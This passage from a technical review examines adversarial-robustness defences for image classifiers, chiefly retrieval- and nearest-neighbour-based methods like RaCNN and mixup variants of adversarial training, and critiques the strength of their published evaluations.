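The two columns come from different attacks, so part of the gap between them may reflect a weaker attack on the neighbour vote. For example, a gradient attack on the neighbour vote made one adversarially trained network look very robust, but the Boundary attack, which uses only final decisions, found much smaller perturbations, averaging about 2.0 on the first hundred test images. On a network trained as an autoencoder, the gradient attack did better on every image, so neither type of attack would have been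 enough by itself.

A year later, Sitawarin and Wagner (2020), in *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*, showed that their original attack had also been too weak. They tested it on a plain nearest-neighbour classifier for 3s and 5s, where an exact but slow method can find the smallest successful change when k = 1. That change averaged 2.48, compared with 3.43 for the old attack (39% more) and 2.75 for the new one.

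The new attack updates the list of nearby examples as it changes the image, whereas the old one fixed the list at the start. It also makes several attempts, some starting from real images of a wrong class. If the old attack overshot by 39% on neural features too, the ordinary network's 2.11 would fall to about 1.52, barely above the 1.47 it had without the neighbour vote. This estimate is rough because the setting and some details of the attack were different.

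Sitawarin and Wagner used the new attack on Deep kNN, on a single-layer version of it, and on a small copy of the web-scale search defence. All three could look robust under a weaker attack, but none was more robust than an adversarially trained network. *AdvKnn* (2019) takes a related approach, using a differentiable block to approximate the distribution of the nearest neighbours and provide estimated gradients for standard attacks.

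### Projecting an image back onto the manifold

The full web-scale defence, from Abhimanyu Dubey and colleagues' *Defense Against Adversarial Images using Web-Scale Nearest-Neighbor Search*, averages the network's predictions for an image's 50 nearest neighbours, giving more weight to confident predictions. The best version, which searched a billion web images chosen to match the ImageNet classes, kept 46.2% accuracy on ImageNet when the attacker used the same network but ignored the search. When the defence searched only the 1.3 million ImageNet training images, which RaCNN also uses, accuracy under the same attack was 28.6%.

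Dubey and colleagues designed two attacks against their own defence. One raises the loss on the image and its neighbours together. The other directly alters the features used for the lookup, so that the search returns different neighbours. Although both attacks used only ten steps, they left the defence with limited robustness when the attacker had access to the defender's collection. Dubey and colleagues conclude that the defence does not work against an attacker who knows everything about it.

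Defense-GAN and PixelDefend use a generative model instead of stored images. They replace the input with a nearby image that the model can produce, and pass only that image to the classifier. Zhao and Cho object that such methods do nothing about errors on the manifold. An attacker who searches latent codes, as Stutz and colleagues did, produces images that already lie on the generator's manifold. An ideal projection onto the same manifold would leave these images unchanged, so the classifier would still misclassify them. A real projection is imperfect and may change some of them, but the attacker can account for this by including the projection in the attack.

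RaCNN has the same weakness in principle. If the stored collection represents the manifold well, an on-manifold adversarial example has plausible neighbours, so retrieval corrects little and the defence depends mainly on local mixup.

Three input transformations outscored RaCNN under PGD, but this is also weak evidence of which defences would survive a stronger attack. Tramèr and colleagues list the work that introduced the transformations among the randomised defences that adaptive attacks have broken, so the attacks used to score the transformations were too weak.

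### RaCNN's threat model

The rule Zhao and Cho's tests most clearly break is to attack the whole defence. The direct attack left out the retrieval engine, and the retrieval attack optimised the loss of a different classifier. A higher loss on that classifier doesn't necessarily make RaCNN more likely to fail, so the retrieval attack also breaks the rule about choosing a suitable loss.

Zhao and Cho say that the non-differentiable retrieval engine adds to RaCNN's robustness, but the nearest-neighbour attacks suggest that this benefit would not survive an adaptive attack. Only the selection of the K closest images is abrupt. The distances used to select them change smoothly with the input, because an ordinary network computes the features being compared. An attacker can therefore use Sitawarin and Wagner's method to pull the input's lookup features towards those of stored images from another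 class. RaCNN's use of locality-sensitive hashing, a fast approximate search, probably wouldn't prevent this, because Deep kNN used the same kind of search in the test that reduced it to 17.44%.

RaCNN may even be easier to attack than Deep kNN's majority vote, which an attacker can flip only by making many of the neighbours come from the wrong class. In RaCNN, one such neighbour could be enough if the attacker also raises its attention weight above one half. A full attack would target the lookup, the attention weights and the final classifier together, and would update the neighbours every few steps. Against the version that picks neighbours at random from a longer list, it would also average gradients over many picks. Zhao and Cho don't mention averaging in their Carlini-Wagner test of that version, so the version's large gain in robustness may partly reflect an attack that didn't account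 for the randomness.

RaCNN held up best against the Boundary attack, which doesn't need gradients. This counts in RaCNN's favour, because the attack should have done comparatively well if masked gradients were RaCNN's only protection. But Sitawarin and Wagner found that the attack was extremely slow against classifiers that use neighbour votes and did not always succeed. An attack that estimates gradients from RaCNN's output probabilities, like the one that defeated k-Winners Take All, would be a more demanding test.

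The later evaluations do not settle the question. Neither Tramèr and colleagues nor Sitawarin and Wagner included RaCNN. Dubey and colleagues list it in a comparison, with the same 25.9% under grey-box PGD that Zhao and Cho report, but they did not run their two search-aware attacks on it.

### Can the stored images stay secret?

Defenders can reply that few real attackers know everything about a defence. A cloud service, which Zhao and Cho suggest as a use for RaCNN, can keep its stored images private. Dubey and colleagues tested how much this secrecy helps by giving the attacker 500 million images, as many as the defender had, and varying the overlap between the two collections. The defence worked when the overlap was small, but accuracy fell rapidly as the overlap grew. They acknowledge that relying on a private collection is security by obfuscation, but consider it practical because an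 outsider would struggle to obtain the same hundreds of millions of images.

They add that accuracy figures may exaggerate what an attacker gains. In many of the errors they saw, the model confused similar classes, such as a golden retriever and a Labrador. Someone who wants an objectionable picture to pass as harmless needs a much bigger change than that.

The argument for secrecy fits a private collection of web images better than RaCNN as tested. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, RaCNN's supposedly hidden images were the standard training sets, which anyone can download. An attacker who guessed this would have had all the same images. Sitawarin and Wagner point out that the stored examples of a nearest-neighbour classifier are in some sense equivalent to a network's weights. Hiding them therefore makes an attack harder, but doesn't show that the classifier would be robust if they leaked.

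A more recent design, from Braakman's (2025) TU Delft master's thesis *Retrieval-Augmentation for Adversarial Robust Visual Classification*, makes the whole retrieval process differentiable, so PGD can follow gradients through it. The method works on top of a pre-trained network and needs only one or two stored examples per class, or between 1,000 and 2,000 images for ImageNet. Braakman reports 80.1% accuracy on clean ImageNet images and 64.7% under PGD, compared with 60.2% and 25.9% for RaCNN.

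Braakman tested the method on three datasets with two white-box attacks and one black-box attack, using several norms, which answers one of the main objections to RaCNN's tests. But the abstract gives the 64.7% without a perturbation limit or number of steps, and either could change the figure greatly. It also reports that the method stays robust as PGD grows stronger, when other defences start to degrade. That would be impressive at ordinary perturbation limits, but if accuracy stayed high at limits large enough to erase the object, it would suggest masked gradients, which can occur even in a differentiable design. Braakman found that robustness emerged when the classifier relied entirely on retrieved examples, so the most informative next test would be an attack on how those examples are chosen.

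## Adding mixed and on-manifold examples to adversarial training

After Tramèr and colleagues broke Mixup Inference, nearly all the remaining robustness came from adversarial training. It therefore makes sense to study mixing as an addition to adversarial training as well as a replacement for it. Local mixup trains on random blends instead of searching for the worst inputs, as adversarial training does.

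Researchers have combined these ideas by searching for the worst-case images on the data manifold, searching for the worst-case blends, and mixing already attacked images. The gains against strong pixel attacks are small. The best mixing method in *Adversarially Optimized Mixup for Robust Classification* (Bunk, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2021) improved on plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10 by 1.4 percentage points with a small network and 0.7 with a large one. On-manifold training does more for clean accuracy and for robustness to latent attacks, but by itself it gives no protection against PGD.

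### Adversarial training in latent space

Stutz and colleagues turned their search for on-manifold adversarial examples into a training method. It solves

min over w of Σ max over ζ of L(f(dec(zₙ + ζ); w), yₙ), subject to ‖ζ‖∞ ≤ η

where w stands for the classifier's weights and zₙ is the latent code of the n-th training image. This is adversarial training with the search moved from pixels to latent codes.

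On-manifold adversarial training considerably reduced test error on FONTS, where the drawing program serves as a perfect decoder. The reduction was largest with few training images, and the benefit remained when a learned decoder was used. The gain was still clear on EMNIST but smaller on Fashion-MNIST and the CelebA faces. Stutz and colleagues plot these results as curves without exact figures, and they attribute the smaller gains to decoders that capture clothing and faces poorly.

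A second experiment supports that explanation. It replaced the decoder with six numbers that control how an image is shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated, and searched for the values that gave the highest loss. This restored the gain on both EMNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and worked better than applying the same transformations at random. Random changes to the latent codes didn't help.

That is discouraging for local mixup, which also relies on random draws. But the random changes to the codes stayed within a small limit, whereas local mixup draws from the whole hull of an image's neighbours.

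The decoder also has to keep the classes apart. With one decoder for all classes, test error on FONTS and EMNIST was slightly higher than with ordinary training, because the search sometimes turned one character into another while training still used the original label.

None of this made ordinary PGD succeed much less often. Adversarial training on pixels does resist PGD, but on FONTS it needed roughly 1.5 to 2 times as many images to match the accuracy of ordinary training. When Stutz and colleagues combined the two kinds of adversarial training, clean accuracy improved but some of the robustness to PGD was lost.

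### Training against both kinds of attack

Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020), in *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, tested a similar combination on more varied images. To avoid the problem of an inexact manifold, they built a dataset, OM-ImageNet, in which every image lies exactly on an image generator's manifold. They took 69,480 training images and 7,200 test images from ten broad ImageNet classes, and trained the generator, StyleGAN, on the training images. For every image, they then searched for the latent code whose output looked most like it, and replaced the image with that output.

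Their method, Dual Manifold Adversarial Training (DMAT), adds the worst pixel loss to the worst latent loss:

min over θ of Σ [ max over δ of L(f(g(zᵢ) + δ), yᵢ) + max over ζ of L(f(g(zᵢ + ζ)), yᵢ) ]

Here g is the generator and θ stands for the classifier's parameters. The pixel change δ has an L-infinity limit of 4/255, and the latent change ζ has a limit of 0.02. Training used five attack steps and testing used 50:

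| Training | Clean images | Pixel PGD | Worst of three pixel attacks | Latent PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.72% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.26% |
| Adversarial, pixels | 73.31% | 38.88% | 38.80% | 7.23% |
| Adversarial, latent codes | 78.10% | 0.25% | 0.10% | 27.53% |
| DMAT | 77.96% | 37.86% | 36.66% | 20.53% |

Compared with adversarial training on pixels, DMAT gained 13.3 points of accuracy under the latent attack and 4.7 on clean images, but lost 2.1 under the worst pixel attack. This is a good trade-off, but the pixel robustness still came from training on pixel attacks. The network trained only on latent attacks had close to zero accuracy under PGD. It kept 21.68% under FGSM, so testing with FGSM alone would have hidden this weakness.

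The ImageNet figures in Xiao and colleagues' comparison of pixel and latent attacks match the ordinary and pixel-trained rows of this table to the last digit. They almost certainly describe OM-ImageNet, which has ten classes and reconstructed pictures, and not ImageNet as a whole.

The latent column gives little reason to expect random blends to remove on-manifold errors. Here the manifold was exact, and training searched it for errors at every step, yet a longer search of the same space still cut accuracy from 78.10% to 27.53%. Some of those errors may not be real, because a single generator covered all ten classes and a latent change could in principle alter the correct label. But if that had happened often during training, clean accuracy should have fallen, as it did when Stutz and colleagues used one decoder for every class, and here it rose.

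DMAT did better than pixel training under all seven attacks that neither method had trained on. Accuracy rose from 19.76% to 31.78% under an attack that adds fog, and from 41.98% to 51.36% under an L2 attack. Most of the improvement carried over to the original photographs, which may lie off the generator's manifold. There, accuracy under the L2 attack rose from 39.72% to 48.42%, although accuracy under PGD fell from 37.32% to 34.63%. The L1 results for the original photographs are identical to the OM-ImageNet results for all four adversarially trained networks, which suggests a copying error.

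The trade-off depends on the kind of adversarial training. Lin and colleagues also added latent attacks to TRADES, a variant that penalises the network for changing its prediction under attack. Accuracy under the latent attack rose from 8.92% to 26.82%, but this time accuracy under PGD dropped by 3.5 points.

### Searching for the worst blend

*Manifold attack* searches near the data without a generative model. It trains on the blends with the highest loss, using gradient steps to find their mixing weights. After each step, it projects the weights so that none is negative and they sum to one.

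On ImageNet, the method applied one such step to the mixing weight of two randomly paired images. Large steps gave 63.62% error on adversarial examples, compared with 75.57% for ordinary mixup and 81.69% without mixing. Smaller steps gave 70.82%, and their error on clean images was slightly lower than mixup's, at 31.82% compared with 32.13%.

These adversarial examples came from a single FGSM step against a different network, which is one of the weakest tests. The comparison also leaves out adversarial training. Like ordinary mixup, the method only covers the lines between images, so there is little reason to expect it to withstand PGD.

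The better evidence for the search is that it improves generalisation. Adding the search to MixMatch, a method that already uses mixup, reduced the average test error over four runs from 12.65% to 10.57% on CIFAR-10 with only 250 labelled images and a large unlabelled set.

*Manifold attack* also includes an experiment very close to local mixup with a worst-case search. The task was to map data to two dimensions while keeping similar points close together. The blends came either from an example and its four nearest neighbours or from random pairs. For tiny images of digits, the loss on new examples was 0.58 without blends, 0.24 with neighbours and 0.20 with random pairs. For points from a smooth S-shaped surface, neighbours gave a lower loss than random pairs (0.55 against 0.63), but the results varied so much between runs that the difference may be due to chance.

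The paper's explanation is that mixing neighbours chosen by pixel distance can produce digits that lie off the manifold. This is plausible, particularly because with only 50 training digits, even the nearest ones may have been far apart. But random pairs should leave the manifold at least as easily. The mixing weights may matter more. For random pairs, the initial weights usually favoured one image heavily. For neighbours, the method divided random numbers by their sum, which favours the middle of the hull. The experiment therefore compares uneven blends of distant images with more even blends of closer ones, and it can't show which difference mattered.

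### Why adversarial training might need blends

Adversarial training overfits badly. Bunk and colleagues note that a network can learn to classify nearly 100% of its attacked training images correctly, while the best CIFAR-10 networks of the time typically managed less than 50% on attacked test images. More data should help, and several groups had used large collections of unlabelled images, but these are expensive or unavailable in fields like medicine. Blending existing training images provides extra examples and takes very little computation.

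In *Guided Interpolation for Adversarial Training*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) call a training example attackable if PGD can still make the network misclassify it. As training continues, fewer examples remain attackable, and the rest provide little information about where the decision boundary should be. In their CIFAR-10 run, the attackable share dropped sharply after the 30th pass through the data, when they reduced the learning rate. Accuracy on attacked test images began to fall at the same point. Mixing examples supplied new attackable ones and raised that accuracy.

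### Attack first or mix first

Lamb, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Interpolated Adversarial Training*, attack first. Each update has four steps:

1. Mix pairs of clean images and compute the loss.
2. Attack the original images with PGD.
3. Mix pairs of the attacked images, with their original labels in the same proportions, and compute the loss.
4. Average the two losses and update the network.

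The mixing can use either ordinary mixup or Manifold Mixup. The main gain is in clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training increased the clean error from 4.43% to 12.32%, but the interpolated version increased it only to 6.45%. Lamb and colleagues report that the two methods are about equally robust, including under PGD attacks of up to 1,000 steps.

Lamb and colleagues suspect that adversarial training makes a network's features retain too much irrelevant detail. To test this, they froze the features and trained a small network on top to memorise random labels. It reached 97% accuracy on features from adversarial training alone, but only 71% on features from adversarial training combined with Manifold Mixup. Features that discard more detail make memorising harder, and they may also generalise better.

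*Interpolated Joint Space Adversarial Training for Robust and Generalizable Defenses* (2021) argues that blending images after attacking them weakens the attack. Suppose the attack brightens a pixel by eight levels in one image and darkens the same pixel by eight in the other. An equal blend cancels both changes, so the attack has no effect on that pixel in the training image. The paper's method therefore blends first and then attacks, using both blends of images and blends of latent codes.

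Bunk and colleagues compared the two orders in pixel space. They also tried a third approach, which blends two perturbed images,

x̃ = λ(xᵢ + δᵢ) + (1 − λ)(xⱼ + δⱼ)

and adjusts both perturbations to increase the loss on the blend. The full version adjusts λ as well. On CIFAR-10, with an 18-layer network and a limit of 8/255, the accuracies were:

| Training | Clean images | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
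|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 83.3% | 49.8% | 47.3% |
| Attack, then mix | 82.5% | 49.7% | 46.6% |
| Mix, then attack | 78.5% | 51.9% | 47.1% |
| Attack through the blend, λ fixed | 80.5% | 52.2% | 48.2% |
| Attack through the blend, λ adjusted | 79.8% | 54.0% | 48.7% |

Mixing before the attack helped against PGD, as expected from the objection, but the gain disappeared under AutoAttack. Attacking before mixing did slightly worse than plain adversarial training on every measure. That row leaves out the clean blends used in Interpolated Adversarial Training, so it is consistent with the improvement in clean accuracy that Lamb and colleagues found, but it suggests that much of that improvement may come from the clean blends.

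Bunk and colleagues attribute their method's advantage to the larger region that the attack can search, but the region is larger only when the attack also adjusts λ. With λ fixed, each pixel of the blend moves by λδᵢ + (1 − λ)δⱼ. This is a weighted average of two changes of at most eight levels, so it is also at most eight levels, and an attack on the finished blend can reach exactly the same images. The extra 1.1 points under AutoAttack with λ fixed must therefore come from something else, such as the attack's random starting points or chance variation between training runs. Adjusting λ added another 0.5 points.

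With a larger, 34-layer network, the full method raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 51.99% to 52.69% and lowered clean accuracy from 86.20% to 85.04%. If the test used all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of half a percentage point, so the 0.7-point gain under AutoAttack is barely distinguishable from noise. Masked gradients are unlikely to explain the results, since AutoAttack's one gradient-free attack rarely found adversarial examples that the others had missed.

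On CIFAR-100, which has only 500 training images per class, the full method raised accuracy under 100-step PGD from 24.9% to 29.1% and lowered clean accuracy by 4.7 points. The 4.2-point gain is the same as on CIFAR-10 with the 18-layer network, but larger relative to the starting accuracy. Mixing and then attacking alone reached 28.5%. Bunk and colleagues give no AutoAttack results for CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack removed most of the advantage that mixing had under PGD.

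They also tried mixing hidden features instead of pixels, as in Manifold Mixup. This changed robust accuracy by at most 0.1 points, so the choice of space made almost no difference once adversarial training was in place, even though it is central to the arguments for manifold-based mixing.

### Mixing an image with its own adversarial version

*Adversarial Vertex Mixup* (Lee, Lee and Yoon, 2020) needs no second image. It computes an adversarial perturbation δ for an image x and doubles it to get the adversarial vertex, x + 2δ. Training then uses a random point on the line from x to the vertex.

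The label changes along the line, starting at x with all the probability on the true class. At the vertex, the true class gets 10% and the other nine classes share the rest equally, so on CIFAR-10 every class gets 10% and the label carries no information. The ordinary adversarial example, x + δ, lies halfway, so its label gives 55% to the true class and 5% to each of the others. Standard adversarial training would give the true class 100%.

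Lee and colleagues compared this with standard adversarial training and with label smoothing, which keeps the adversarial examples but softens their labels. These are the CIFAR-10 accuracies, where the last column is a version of PGD that uses the Carlini-Wagner loss:

| Training | Clean images | PGD, 20 steps | Carlini-Wagner loss, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 86.88% | 46.34% | 47.35% |
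| With label smoothing (80% on the true class) | 87.28% | 50.87% | 50.60% |
| Adversarial Vertex Mixup | 93.24% | 58.23% | 53.63% |

The gain is 11.9 points under PGD but only 6.3 when the attacker switches to the Carlini-Wagner loss. Label smoothing alone gives about half of the 6.3-point gain, so soft labels again account for much of mixing's apparent effect. However, label smoothing hardly contributes to the improvement in clean accuracy.

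Lee and colleagues also noticed the gap between the attacks and found it worse on harder datasets such as CIFAR-100. They suggest that training on straight lines between points makes a network generalise only to the kinds of perturbation used in training, and warn that the method may not withstand other attacks. To check for masked gradients, they transferred adversarial examples from other networks, and these were less effective than direct attacks. That rules out severe masking, but it doesn't establish that the direct attacks were strong enough.

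Lee and colleagues' highest scores deserve more suspicion. They combined the method with Feature Scatter, which creates its adversarial examples by considering several images together, and reported 82.31% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20 steps of PGD, but 69.50% under 100 steps with the Carlini-Wagner loss. The result was also sensitive to the labels, as lowering the true class's share at the vertex from 70% to 50% reduced accuracy under PGD by almost 11 points. On CIFAR-100, the combined network was slightly more accurate under FGSM (78.92%) than on clean images (78.62%), which they attribute to training points that lie far along the adversarial direction. Whatever the cause, an attack that raises accuracy is not a valid test of robustness, and an attacker with a better loss would probably find more errors.

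### Straight lines and flat neighbourhoods

Chen and colleagues think that mixup and adversarial training push a network towards incompatible behaviour. Mixup trains it to change its prediction steadily from one class to the next, while adversarial training teaches it to keep the prediction constant around each image, which implies an abrupt change somewhere between the classes. Their plots of predictions between aeroplanes and trucks show the expected difference, with a sharp switch after plain adversarial training and a gradual change when they added mixup.

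They propose guided interpolation as a compromise, which blends only examples that were attackable in the previous pass through the data, and always in equal parts. Fixing the weight at 0.5 sets the target prediction at the midpoint but not elsewhere between the two images, so the prediction can stay flat near both. About 90% of these blends remained attackable throughout training, far more than with random mixup, and accuracy under 20-step PGD was higher. Since the method changes both the choice of partners and the weights, this comparison doesn't establish that the slope of the predictions between images was the problem.

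The conflict may also be smaller than it looks. If some pixel value differs by the full brightness range between an aeroplane and a truck, a perturbation limit of 8/255 covers only the first 3% of the line between them. There, mixup's target label is at least 97% "aeroplane", and adversarial training's is 100%. Local mixup would create a sharper conflict because it mixes closer examples. If the partners were ten times closer, the same limit would cover almost a third of the line. Where they belong to different classes, mixup's label for the original class could then fall to 69%, while adversarial training's would still be 100%.

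Studies disagree about whether mixup improves adversarial training. Chen and colleagues found that it does, but Bunk and colleagues cite earlier work by Eric Wong and colleagues in which adversarial training with mixup did worse than a well-tuned version without it. Overfitting could explain both results. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, plain adversarial training lost robustness late in training, so mixup could help by reducing that loss. If tuning or early stopping has already prevented the loss, mixup has less room to help.
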